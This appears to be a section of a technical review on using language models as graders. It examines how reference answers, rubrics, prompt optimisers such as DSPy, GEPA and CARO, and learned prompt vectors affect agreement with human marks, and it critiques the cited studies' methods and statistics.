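An agreement study can show that a grader usually gives the same mark as an expert, but not how the grader reached it. The grader may have compared the answer with the reference or relied on information learned in training. Some researchers have therefore kept the questions, answers and graders the same and changed the reference. If nothing else in the prompt changes, any difference in the marks beyond run-to-run noise must be due to the change in the reference.

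### Physics questions with correct and false solutions

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) at Durham University tested five models as graders of physics questions, essays and plots. Of the experiments in this section, theirs covers the most kinds of work.

The main evidence about references comes from 1,151 questions from school exams and university textbooks, most of them worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, and three people marked each one against the official solution, with the majority deciding the mark. The language-model graders marked every answer under three conditions: with no solution, with the official solution and with a false solution. The researchers had a model create the false solutions by mechanically altering the official answer, for example by flipping its sign, doubling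 the main number or changing it by a factor of ten.

In the table, error is the average gap between the grader's mark and the human mark, as a percentage of the marks available.

| Grader | Error: none / official / false solution | Rank correlation: none / official / false solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% / 8.3% / 38.1% | 0.80 / 0.86 / 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% / 6.5% / 24.9% | 0.82 / 0.89 / 0.72 |
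| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% / 7.0% / 21.6% | 0.85 / 0.87 / 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% / 11.2% / 36.9% | 0.72 / 0.82 / 0.59 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% / 10.1% / 38.4% | 0.82 / 0.83 / 0.62 |

The official solution reduced every grader's error, though only slightly for Grok. The false solution raised every grader's error above its level with no solution, and this increase was far larger than the reduction from the official solution. On the 652 answers that people had given full marks, graders with a false solution deducted 29% to 60% of the marks on average. The comparison between official and false solutions is the cleanest because the prompts were otherwise identical, whereas the prompt without a solution also lacked an instruction to be strict about what earns credit.

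Individual human markers had an error of 5.1%, lower than any grader's. That figure is slightly too low, because each marker's own vote counted towards the majority used as the standard.

With false solutions, every correlation fell, and Grok's dropped to 0.62 from 0.82 with no solution. Yeadon and colleagues describe the ranking as intact, which overstates the result, but much of the order did survive because the graders still gave correct answers a good share of their marks. Some of the remaining correlation may also come from the questions. If the calculation used raw marks, questions worth more marks would tend to rank higher whoever marked them.

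Without the official solution, all five graders gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero. With it, they did so for only two. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) report the same leniency in *LLM judges can be too generous when there is no reference answer*, and it matters most when an optimiser rewards whatever the grader accepts. But with the solution, the number of fully correct answers to which all five graders gave zero rose from 9 to 12, perhaps because a solution gives the grader a narrower template to match. One rejected answer gave the difference between two sports fields as 9.361 yards, where the textbook rounds to 9.4.

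A reference can also settle what the question means. One of the 13 overrated answers gave the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool as 4.2 million newtons, which is the force of the water alone. The textbook's answer, 28 million newtons, includes the force of the air pressing down on the water. A grader without that answer could not know whether to include the air.

The study also used 771 Durham University exam questions. The graders had no solutions to these because the university doesn't release them. Errors were 20% to 25%, and rank correlations with the question setters' marks were 0.61 to 0.69. These questions are longer and harder than the others, so the difference in results doesn't show how much solutions would have helped. Models wrote the answers to all the exam and textbook questions, and graders may do worse on students' work.

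### Essays and plots

Essays have no single correct solution to give a grader. The researchers used 60 scripts, each with five essays of about 300 words on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Five experienced markers had marked every script out of 100. The language models graded with no guidance, with the guidance the human markers had used, or with that guidance and essays from five marked scripts as examples. The comparison excludes those five scripts, leaving 55.

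| | Average mark | Standard deviation | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 (between two markers) | 0.05 (between two markers) |
| Graders, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Graders, guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Graders, guidance and examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The graders' errors and correlations in the table compare the average of the five graders' marks with the average of the five people's. Guidance alone changed little. The marked examples brought the graders' average mark close to the human average and cut the error by three quarters, but the graders' ranking of the scripts was still almost unrelated to the human ranking.

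The narrow range of marks in the examples could explain this. In the prompt template, the marks run from 12.2 to 14.2 out of 20 (61 to 71 out of 100), which spans the 5th to the 95th percentile of the human averages. If those averages are roughly normally distributed, a grader that gave every script 66 without reading it would be off by about 2.4 marks on average, a smaller error than that of the five graders together.

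The graders may still be able to judge essays, because the human markers barely agreed on the ranking either. The reliability of a single person's marks was only 0.035, and averaging five people's marks raises it to about 0.15. A grader's correlation with the human average is limited to the square root of that reliability, so even a flawless grader could reach only about 0.39. A good but imperfect grader would score lower, and 55 scripts are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from zero. DeepSeek-V3.2 reproduced its own ranking fairly well from run to run, with a correlation above 0.8, so its marks reflected something stable in the essays, but these human marks can't show whether that was quality.

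GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini marked 1,400 plots from 100 programming submissions without a reference. They used a scale from 0 to 5 with a description of each level, and their rank correlations with the human marks were 0.84 to 0.91. Labelled axes and sensible units are easy to check, and the plots were easier to rank because the submissions varied widely in quality. Submissions written by models averaged 41 marks out of 70, compared with 64 for those written by students. The graders also saw the notebook leading up to each plot. The researchers didn't test whether the graders would follow a misleading description of the scale.

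### Graders that refuse the reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee and colleagues found what looks like the opposite problem. They took factual questions from four datasets and replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. In a random swap, the new reference was an answer of the same type from another question. For example, the reference for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. The grader was supposed to mark against the reference it was given, so an answer that named Bing Russell should have been marked correct.

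The next table shows how some of the 13 graders scored on one of the datasets, NQ-Open, after random swaps. A grader that always followed the reference would score 100% in both columns.

| Grader | Accepts an answer that matches the false reference | Rejects the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 74.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 74.9% | 64.6% |
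| Qwen-3-30B | 50.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 98.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 92.6% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly three quarters of the answers that matched the reference it was given. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it rejected 86%. Larger models were not reliably better, but GPT-5 was. Its accuracy fell by at most 2.8 percentage points across all four datasets and both kinds of swap.

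Lee and colleagues have good evidence that the graders' own knowledge caused the refusals. When they chose a false reference that matched the grader's own wrong answer, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. Swapping in a famous person's name lowered accuracy more than swapping in an obscure one, and accuracy fell more on questions about stable facts than on questions about fast-changing ones. The researchers also read 50 explanations from cases where asking GPT-4o to reason step by step had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o relied on outside knowledge over the reference.

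### Why one study finds deference and the other refusal

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly tested different answers. Suppose a typo in the reference for the unconscious patient changes the glucagon dose from 1 mg to 10 mg. A grader that would give the correct dose if asked could respond in four ways.

| How the grader handles the conflict | Answer with the true dose, 1 mg | Answer that matches the reference, 10 mg |
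|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference | Rejects | Accepts |
| Follows its own knowledge | Accepts | Rejects |
| Accepts only if both agree with the answer | Rejects | Rejects |
| Accepts if either agrees with the answer | Accepts | Accepts |

The Durham study paired correct physics answers with false solutions. A wrong answer from GPT-3.5 would match a false solution only by accident. Lee and colleagues tested both correct answers and answers that matched the false reference, and the refusals they emphasise involve the second kind. GPT-4o rejected 92% of true answers when the reference was false, so it seems at least as deferential to the reference as the Durham graders. Its pattern fits a grader that usually accepts an answer only if it agrees with both the reference and the model's own knowledge. Qwen-2.5-72B was closer to accepting agreement with either. The Durham graders may also have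 required agreement with both, since this would produce the same grades as deference on the answers they marked.

Other differences probably contributed. A model may have learned who Mowgli's enemy is, but it has to work out the answer to most physics problems, so it has less basis for rejecting a supplied solution. The false physics solutions also looked much like the true ones. In the other study too, plausible swaps lowered accuracy less than random ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on NQ-Open fell by 13 points with plausible swaps and 37 with random ones.

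Instructions explain part of the difference. The Durham prompt told graders to mark by comparing the answer with the solution. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only the reference and ignore outside knowledge, it lost 23 points after random swaps instead of 37, but it still graded many answers contrary to the reference.

Newer models may also follow references more closely. GPT-5 did, and the Durham graders were newer still. Models with built-in reasoning also seem to follow references more closely. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 7 points after random swaps, while the ordinary version lost 29. In the Durham study, providing a false solution instead of none raised error by 18 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by 29 points for DeepSeek's reasoning model. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step had less consistent effects. It reduced the harm from false solutions for DeepSeek-V3.2.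 For GPT-4o, it improved grading after plausible swaps but worsened it after random swaps on three of the four datasets.

No study has given the same graders both kinds of answer on both kinds of question, so the relative importance of these causes is unknown. With little effort, developers can test their grader by planting some false references and pairing each with a true answer and one that matches the false reference. A grader that rejects both answers will do well while the references are right, but may reject correct answers about events after its training. A grader that follows every reference will repeat any mistakes in them, which is a danger when corrupted labels reach production.

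### When the reference is incomplete

References are more often incomplete or out of date than deliberately false. Feng and colleagues measured how this affects grading on 624 short factual answers. A grader that had only the references and gave a yes-or-no verdict wrongly rejected 66 answers and wrongly accepted five. Most of the wrong rejections involved incomplete references. In a later test, the reference still listed Cleveland as Ohio's largest city, so the grader rejected the correct answer, Columbus.

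Their remedy, FactForm, gives credit to an answer that matches a reference. For other answers, the grader uses a short note of facts from Wikipedia, or its own knowledge if the note isn't enough to decide. The search for facts uses only the question, so a wrong answer can't bias it towards supporting evidence.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 998 new answers, and people checked 400 of them. The table shows two kinds of error on a scale from 0 to 1. The error on wrong answers is the average score the grader gives them, and the error on correct answers is how far their average score falls below a full score.

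| Grader | Error on wrong answers | Error on correct answers | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no grader, references only | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.112 |
| Yes-or-no grader with retrieved facts | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.095 |
| FactForm without retrieved facts | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.087 |
| FactForm | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.077 |

Most of FactForm's advantage over the yes-or-no grader came from letting the model use information beyond the references. Its average error was already 0.087 when the model had only its own knowledge to supplement the references, and adding retrieved facts lowered it to 0.077. The facts helped more on answers that the dataset marks as incorrect, lowering the average error from 0.214 to 0.156.

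The same facts mainly helped the yes-or-no grader catch wrong answers and did surprisingly little to stop it from rejecting correct ones. This is probably because its prompt presented the references and the facts together as evidence, with no rule for what to do when they disagreed. FactForm can accept an answer based on the facts even when it doesn't match a reference, so extra evidence may be of limited use unless the grader's instructions let that evidence outweigh a missing match.

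With that permission, FactForm gave wrong answers more credit than the yes-or-no grader did. In one case, the reference answer for a gale was 8 on the Beaufort scale of wind strength, but FactForm accepted 9 because the retrieved note listed gales as 8 and 9. The yes-or-no grader with only the references was also more accurate than FactForm on answers that the dataset marks as correct. FactForm cost about four times as much per answer.

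The advantage may also depend on the model. All the figures in the table come from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the grader, FactForm's average error on the 285 answers that every method scored was 0.071, compared with about 0.050 for methods that used only the references. The difference was not statistically significant, but FactForm showed no advantage with that model.

### Weaker graders with a reference and stronger ones without

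A good reference can make up for a large difference in ability between models that grade whether answers are correct. In the mathematics test by Chandak and colleagues, a very small model with the reference answers graded far better than a very large one without them.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) studied how the quality of references affects grading, using human labels of correctness for 1,200 model-written answers. Graders could agree well with people overall and still grade less well on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people more closely when given good references than GPT-4o did when given worse ones written by a model. Both models had references, so this comparison doesn't show how GPT-4o would have done without them.

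References help less when correctness is only part of what matters. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open-weight models choose the better of two responses to an instruction. The pairs came from five sets that people had already judged, and GPT-4o wrote the references. The models' average accuracy was 72.3% with a simple prompt and 79.1% with a reference and detailed instructions for using it.

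The reference itself added about five points of that 6.8-point gain, since an improved prompt without one reached 73.7%. Instructions also mattered, because adding the reference to a simple prompt with little guidance on how to use it gave only 74.0%.

The next table uses the improved prompts and shows a selection of the models.

| Grader | Accuracy without a reference | Accuracy with GPT-4o's reference |
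|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 87.6% |

Weak models gained the most from having a reference. Gemma 2 9B with one matched Llama 3.1 70B without one, but the other small models stayed well behind. None of the 11 models graded as accurately with GPT-4o's references as GPT-4o did without any, so GPT-4o would have been the better grader if only accuracy mattered. A weaker grader makes sense when one reference can be used to grade many answers and the stronger model is too expensive to grade them all. These models are old, so the pattern is more informative than the percentages.

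### References written by models

Model-written references cost little to produce, but the model that writes them can make the same mistake as the answering system. The grader will then mark the wrong answer as correct because it matches the reference.

A reference that the grader writes itself also seems unlikely to help much, since it adds no outside information. The 11 models in the study by Shi and colleagues averaged 72.3% accuracy with the simple prompt, 73.3% when they wrote their own references before choosing, and 74.0% when that same prompt contained GPT-4o's references instead. GPT-4o's accuracy did not reliably improve when it used its own references. It fell from 86.9% to 86.3% with one pair of prompts and rose from 86.8% to 87.6% with another.

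Human-edited references were more useful to strong graders. On a set of deliberately difficult pairs, they improved the grading of every leading model that Shi and colleagues tested. This fits the idea that a reference helps most when it contains something the grader doesn't already know.

Giving grader models the same references, from GPT-4o, also raised agreement between pairs of them from 76.6% to 81.4%. Accuracy rose too, so much of the added agreement probably came from better grading, but some may have come from shared mistakes.

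### Grading where no reference exists

For some judgements, nobody can write a correct answer in advance. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) studied one such judgement in *TASTE*, where models choose between two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model made the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score 50%, and the margin of error with 92 pairs is about 10 points, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing.

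Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. General ability doesn't seem to be enough for this task, although 92 pairs are too few to rank the models reliably.

Besides lacking a reference, the graders may have struggled because research proposals are hard to judge. The 77% for humans suggests that people often disagree about them too. Giving the graders an expert's written assessment of each proposal, without the final choice, would show how much of the gap a reference could close.

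## Experiments on the grader's prompt: rubrics, checklists and automatic tuning

Developers who cannot get a better reference can still change the grader's prompt. They can copy the experts' rubric into it, ask a model to improve the rubric, break the rubric into a checklist, or have a program search for wording that brings the grades closer to the experts'. RAND compared these options and found that the copied rubric usually worked best. Automatic tuning may do better when it learns from real expert marks, but few studies have set aside enough marked answers to show this.

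### RAND's comparison of five methods

Dev and colleagues gave every grader either the rubric that the human experts had used or something derived from it.

| Method | How the grader marks an answer |
|---|---|
| Single rubric | One request with the experts' rubric, the task and the answer |
| Metaprompting | The same, but a model has first rewritten the rubric to add an expert persona, decision rules and worked examples |
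| List of items | One request for each point the experts require, marked 0 or 1; a program adds up the marks |
| Criteria decomposition | Marks on criteria and sub-criteria that the model o4-mini derived from the rubric, combined with weights that a program fitted |
| DSPy tuning | One request with a prompt that DSPy, a library for building and tuning language-model programs, has rewritten |

Fitting weights and tuning with DSPy both require marked examples. Expert marks were scarce, so GPT-4.1 wrote answers meant to deserve a particular mark, o4-mini marked them, and a program discarded every answer whose mark differed from the intended one. An expert then checked the remaining marks and corrected any errors.

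The researchers tried the methods on four datasets.

| Dataset | What the grader marks | Expert marks |
|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 235 argumentative essays by pupils in grades 6 to 12 | 1 to 6, combined from two or three graders |
| HarmBench | 596 model replies to harmful requests | 0 to 3, the sum of three people's marks |
| BioTAQ | 48 model answers to specialist biology questions | One point for each of 1 to 22 items, averaged over three biologists |
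| TwistDNA | 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA | 0 to 6, from one biologist |

The five graders were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The next table shows each method's mean absolute error as a percentage of the scale, averaged over the five graders, with the lowest and highest in brackets. Dev and colleagues used the list of items only on the two biology datasets and criteria decomposition only on the other two.

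| Dataset | Single rubric | List of items or decomposition | Metaprompting | DSPy tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 12.9% (11.9–13.6) | 15.6% (13.6–18.0), decomposition | 13.5% (12.5–15.2) | 25.8% (13.7–33.3) |
| HarmBench | 11.9% (9.8–14.6) | 25.7% (19.6–38.7), decomposition | 45.4% (43.6–52.4) | 20.5% (11.6–46.9) |
| BioTAQ | 16.8% (12.0–26.3) | 14.6% (13.6–15.5), list | 18.2% (12.9–25.8) | 21.5% (12.2–28.3) |
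| TwistDNA | 5.8% (3.8–10.5) | 9.2% (7.6–13.1), list | 11.7% (4.5–21.4) | 19.0% (18.8–19.8) |

The single rubric had the lowest average error on three of the four datasets. On BioTAQ the list of items did slightly better, but only for the weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5% when it checked one item at a time, while the errors of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o rose by one or two percentage points. With only 48 answers, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

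### Why the machine-made prompts did worse

Dev and colleagues suspect that DSPy tuning and criteria decomposition overfitted to the synthetic examples. That is plausible, but some of the prompts they publish have simpler faults.

The DSPy prompt for essays sets a scale from 1 to 4, but the experts' scale runs from 1 to 6, so an essay that deserves a 6 is marked at least two points too low. The four marked examples in the prompt all have a 3 or a 4. After tuning, three of the five models had errors of at least 30%, or one and a half points. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error was 13.7%, almost the same as with the plain rubric, so its tuned prompt may not have had this fault.

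Other results look like breakdowns rather than poor judgement. On TwistDNA, four models had the same error after DSPy tuning, 18.8%. On HarmBench, four models had errors of 43.6% or 43.7% after metaprompting. Different models rarely make identical mistakes, so either they gave nearly every answer the same mark or a program misread their replies. On HarmBench, the error after DSPy tuning was within about three points of the single rubric's for four of the models, and tuning failed badly only for GPT-4.1. The averages in the table therefore include results from a few broken prompts as well as tolerable ones.

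The machine-made essay criteria reward evidence "from source texts", but the essay tasks had no source texts. A person reviewed the criteria before use and changed nothing. The rewritten rubric from metaprompting also has a gap, because an essay at level 3 on all five of its dimensions doesn't meet the conditions for any overall mark. This evidently did little harm, since metaprompting did almost as well as the original rubric on essays.

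The synthetic examples were probably too easy. The filter kept only answers on which two models agreed, which removed many of the cases where a model's judgement is doubtful and that a grader most needs to learn from. With machine-made criteria, GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 9.0% on the synthetic essays and 14.2% on the real ones.

### How far the RAND result carries

All five models are old by late-2026 standards, and none is a reasoning model. The list of items helped the weaker models most, so models stronger than these five may need even less help with structure, but these data don't show that.

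The main improvement, a 9 to 25 percentage point cut in error, is measured against weak baselines. For HarmBench the baseline was Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for grading but built on the outdated Llama 2 family. For TwistDNA it was GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its series. The significance tests compare each method with these baselines, not with the other methods, so they don't establish, for example, that the single rubric beats metaprompting on essays.

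The comparison with people is also limited. Three administrative assistants marked 47 essays each, and three research assistants marked the 48 biology answers. After adjustment for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1 with the single rubric had an error 3.0 points lower than theirs on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference was not statistically significant. The researchers calculated that the pilots could reliably detect only differences of at least 3.5 points on essays and 8.0 points on biology.

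In HarmBench, the expert total and the grader's score can also mean different things. An expert total of 2 out of 3 can mean that two people counted a reply as harmful and one didn't, while the grader's rubric defines a 2 as "moderate help" with the request. A grader that follows its instructions may therefore differ from the expert total for reasons unrelated to its judgement.

### Does the legal evidence conflict?

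*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026), the survey of legal grading discussed earlier, concludes that a rubric written for the task does the most to raise agreement between model graders and people. RAND found that elaborate criteria made grading worse. These findings are compatible because a rubric can be written for the task without being elaborate.

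The legal studies compare grading with and without an expert's rubric. In a German study that Nagl describes, GPT-5 marked students' exam scripts with and without the sample solution and the examiners' grading scheme. Having both raised its quadratic weighted kappa from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. The grading scheme helped more than the solution. On 205 scripts from four American law-school finals, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it had a bare prompt.

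RAND never tested a grader without a rubric. It found that the experts' rubric worked better than automated attempts to improve on it. Most of its rubrics are also more general than the ones Nagl has in mind. The essay rubric is the same for every topic, and only BioTAQ has a separate list of required points for each question.

The two sources mostly agree where they overlap. Nagl reports that model-generated rubrics are worse than expert ones, and that agreement fell when a model elaborated on rubrics written by people. On the American finals, the most detailed rubric gave the highest agreement, but asking for a separate score on each element of the rubric did not help. These results suggest that detail is useful when it comes from the expert, and that the grader can usually apply it all at once.

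The RAND figures only partly support the idea that the results depend entirely on who wrote the criteria. Machine-made criteria raised every model's error on both datasets where Dev and colleagues tried them. Splitting up the experts' own points did no clear harm on BioTAQ but raised every model's error on TwistDNA, so splitting can hurt even when experts wrote the points. Splitting changed the weights as well as the criteria, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

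In the essay criteria that Dev and colleagues publish, structure and coherence account for 49% of the mark, and language, grammar and spelling for 8%. A program chose these weights because they reduced the error on synthetic essays. Nagl argues that fitting weights to scores changes the marking standard, so the examiner should have to approve the result.

Machine-made rubrics may also improve when the model writing them has a reference solution, which it lacked in the comparisons where they fell short. In the Korean bar-exam study mentioned earlier, a model derived the rubrics from experts' solutions. The grader's scores tracked the attorneys' fairly closely, even though attorneys had reviewed only 27% of the rubrics.

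Expert rubrics don't always help either. The additions that helped GPT-5 on the German exams lowered the agreement of GPT-5.1, though the study had only 87 scripts. In another study that Nagl describes, practising attorneys judged legal work written at three levels of quality. Their choices between pairs of answers had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for their rubric scores. GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' orderings better when it compared pairs (0.38) than when it used the rubric (0.20). The gap may be smaller for real work, because the researchers produced the three levels by prompting a model and nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers.

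### How prompt optimisers propose, test and keep prompts

A person who tunes a grader reads its mistakes, guesses at the cause and edits the prompt. Prompt optimisers automate this loop.

ProTeGi, published in 2023, follows the human routine closely. Suppose an expert failed the answer that recommends giving fruit juice to an unconscious patient, but the grader passed it.

1. ProTeGi runs the current prompt on a batch of marked answers and collects the errors.
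2. It shows a model the prompt with a few of these errors and asks what in the prompt could have caused them. The reply might be that the prompt rewards each required point but has no rule about dangerous additions.
3. It asks the model to edit the prompt to fix this, for example by failing any answer that gives an unconscious patient something by mouth. It also asks for paraphrases of the edited prompt.
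4. It tries each candidate on a small random sample of marked answers and spends further tests on the ones that look promising.
5. It keeps the best few and starts again from those.

The critique in the second step is often called a "natural-language gradient" because it suggests which way to change the prompt, much as a gradient does for a model's weights. The critique can be wrong, or so narrow that it produces a rule, such as one about fruit juice, that doesn't help with the next question.

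MIPROv2, the optimiser that RAND used through DSPy, first prepares candidate instructions and examples for the prompt, then chooses among them. It runs the grader on marked answers and saves the cases the grader handled well as possible examples. A model then writes several alternative instructions, using a summary of the data, a description of the program and some examples. Next, a search program tries combinations of instructions and examples on small batches, using the results so far to estimate which combination is worth trying next. It periodically tests the leading combinations on the whole validation set, the marked answers used for choosing the prompt. The combination that scores best there becomes the final prompt.

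Because a model writes the instructions from scratch, it can leave out details such as a six-point scale. RAND's prompt had this fault, and a validation set with plenty of essays marked 5 or 6 should have exposed it, which is another reason to doubt the synthetic examples.

GEPA differs mainly in which prompts it keeps. Kleinkop et al. explain that it maintains a pool of prompts and preserves those that do well on different subsets of the marked answers, even if their averages are unremarkable. A prompt good at catching dangerous errors can stay in the pool alongside one good at accepting paraphrases. In each round, GEPA picks a prompt from the pool, runs it on a few answers and shows a model the full record, including the grader's reasoning and feedback on its mistakes. The model then writes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the same answers, GEPA tests it on the whole validation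 set and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average.

### Why the winning score is too high

Each of these optimisers picks the prompt that scored best on the validation set, and part of that score is luck. Suppose 20 prompts all agree with experts on 80% of answers in the long run, and each is tested on 50 answers. If their errors are unrelated, the best one will agree on about 90%. Real candidates share many of their errors, so the inflation is usually smaller. A fair figure still requires a held-out set, meaning answers that played no part in writing or choosing the prompt. Without one, agreement can turn out lower in use than expected, as it did for a code-quality grader whose agreement fell from 80% to 51.9% on a wider set.

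The held-out set also has to be large enough to detect the gain from tuning. Suppose tuning raises a grader's agreement from 80% to 86% by correcting 10% of its marks and making another 4% wrong. With about 150 held-out answers, the 95% interval for that gain would only just exclude zero. A study would need about 300 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Tuning on real expert labels

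RAND's failure with synthetic marks is weak evidence about tuning on real ones. Nagl cites an essay study in which rubrics refined against human-marked answers matched detailed rubrics written by people. The other attempts vary widely in how well their results were measured.

#### The drug-discovery grader

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* reports the rise in alignment from 0.80 to 0.86 mentioned at the start. The grader marks the output of ChatInvent, an AI assistant at AstraZeneca, for completeness, relevance, clarity and staying within its scope. The optimiser's only change to the prompt was to add eight expert-marked examples.

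The ten test questions had four marks each, so the rise amounts to five fewer half-point disagreements across 40 marks, which is far too few to show that the examples helped.

The ten test questions were also among the 30 marked questions that the researchers had already used to choose Gemini 3.1 Pro from four candidate models. This probably inflates both figures more than it inflates the gain. A more direct problem is that the 30 questions came from a pool of 20 original questions in five wordings each. Unless the researchers kept all versions of a question together, some test questions were rewordings of questions used for tuning. For this reason, Nagl recommends splitting by task when a study claims that a grader will work on new exams.

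The starting alignment of 0.80 on the ten test questions is also puzzling, because the disagreements that the study lists for the untuned grader across all 30 questions imply an alignment of about 0.93. The ten questions may have been unusually hard, or the difference may arise because the larger comparison used a majority vote over three runs. The experts' majority never gave the lowest mark for relevance or clarity, so we can't tell from these questions whether the grader would recognise a serious failure on either.

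#### Confusion-aware rubric optimisation

In *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, Chu, Li and colleagues present CARO, a method that counts how often the grader confuses each pair of marks and writes a separate rule for each of the most common confusions. They separate the errors because an optimiser given all kinds at once may write vague rules that fix none of them.

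In the example used for CARO, a grader marks teachers' comments on students' mathematics 0, 1 or 2. It marked 42 of 64 comments wrongly, always too generously. In 25 of the 42, it gave a 1 where the expert gave a 0. CARO shows a model some of those 25 cases, together with comments that the grader marked correctly but was unsure about. According to the model's diagnosis, the grader rewarded phrases such as "some understanding" even when the teacher had analysed nothing. The proposed rule requires specific evidence from the student's work. CARO then checks that the new rules don't undo one another and merges them.

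Chu and colleagues report that CARO outperformed earlier optimisers on teacher-education and science datasets, with GPT-4o mini as the grader. An expert can easily check CARO's diagnosis, which is an advantage over a wholesale rewrite. But CARO picks the final prompt by its kappa on a validation set, so that kappa is biased upward, like any score selected for being the highest. The size of the gain is credible only to the extent that it was measured on enough answers that were not used to choose the prompt.

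#### PromptOps

PromptOps, the framework from Kleinkop et al., has a cleaner way of separating testing from tuning. The grader works through a stream of 500 chatbot replies to online shoppers and marks each reply before the human mark becomes available. An optimiser can learn from the reply only after that. The human mark is the average of three people's ratings from 1 to 5, and Kleinkop et al. don't describe the raters as experts.

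The researchers also changed the mix of scores abruptly after the 214th reply, to test how a tuned grader would perform on different material. The next table shows how much tuning reduced GPT-5.4 nano's error in one kind of stream, compared with the untuned prompt. SIMBA is another DSPy optimiser, which adds rules and examples.

| Tuning method | Just before the change | Just after | At the end |
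|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric rewriting (small version) | 54% | −8% | 32% |
| GEPA | 53% | 1% | 16% |
| GEPA, then choice of examples | 51% | 21% | 27% |
| SIMBA, then rubric rewriting | 58% | 7% | 34% |

Before the change, tuning halved the error. Just after it, most of that advantage was gone, and the grader with the rewritten rubric did worse than it would have without tuning. The optimisers had adapted to the recent mix of scores as well as to the raters' standards. Further tuning restored part of the gain. Retuning whenever recent errors passed a threshold worked better than a fixed schedule in most of the settings tested, and at best it cut GEPA's overall error from 0.59 to 0.49 of a mark. This method needs human marks immediately, and they are seldom available that quickly in practice.

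Each figure in the table is a median of three streams, and the periods just before and after the change contain only 51 replies per stream. Kleinkop et al. had also used streams from the same 600 conversations to narrow 23 configurations to six per model. The results are therefore good evidence that tuning can help and that the benefit can disappear when the material changes, but poor evidence about which optimiser is best. Only two of the 23 configurations offered a good trade-off between error and cost for both models tested.

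#### A larger test, with prompts nobody can read

In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, the same team (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test on English conversations from this benchmark, with 9,615 marked replies for tuning and another 1,941 for testing. They left the model unchanged and placed 32 learned vectors in front of the prompt instead of rewriting it in words.

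Tuning improved agreement for all four models on bias, toxicity and personalisation. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, overtook GPT-5.6 Terra on all three. The toxicity graders also improved on 940 texts from a different dataset, which is stronger evidence than any result on the original benchmark. The headline figures use whichever of two starting points for the vectors did better on the test set. Choosing between only two options on nearly 2,000 replies can't have inflated the scores by much.

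The larger concern is that some untuned graders were misusing the scale. Llama 3.1 8B had partly reversed the toxicity scale, so flipping its marks raised Krippendorff's alpha from −0.54 to 0.39. Some graders also improved when Janusko and colleagues added random, untrained vectors. Part of the gain from tuning therefore came from correcting basic errors in using the scale, and a clearer prompt can correct some of these too. When Qwen 3.5 9B received the full guideline written for the human annotators instead of a short rubric, its agreement on toxicity rose from −0.40 to 0.76 without any tuning. The longer guideline had mixed effects on bias and personalisation, and the tuned vectors outperformed it throughout. The guideline still has the advantage that an expert can read it and object to it, which isn't possible with the 32 vectors.

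## Panels, debates and repeated grading

Besides tuning a single grader's instructions, developers can have each answer graded several times and combine the results. They do this in four main ways.

| Arrangement | How it produces a mark | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | One grader marks the answer several times, and a program takes the average or the majority | Random variation from run to run |
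| Panel | Different models mark the answer separately, and a program combines their marks | Mistakes and preferences peculiar to one model |
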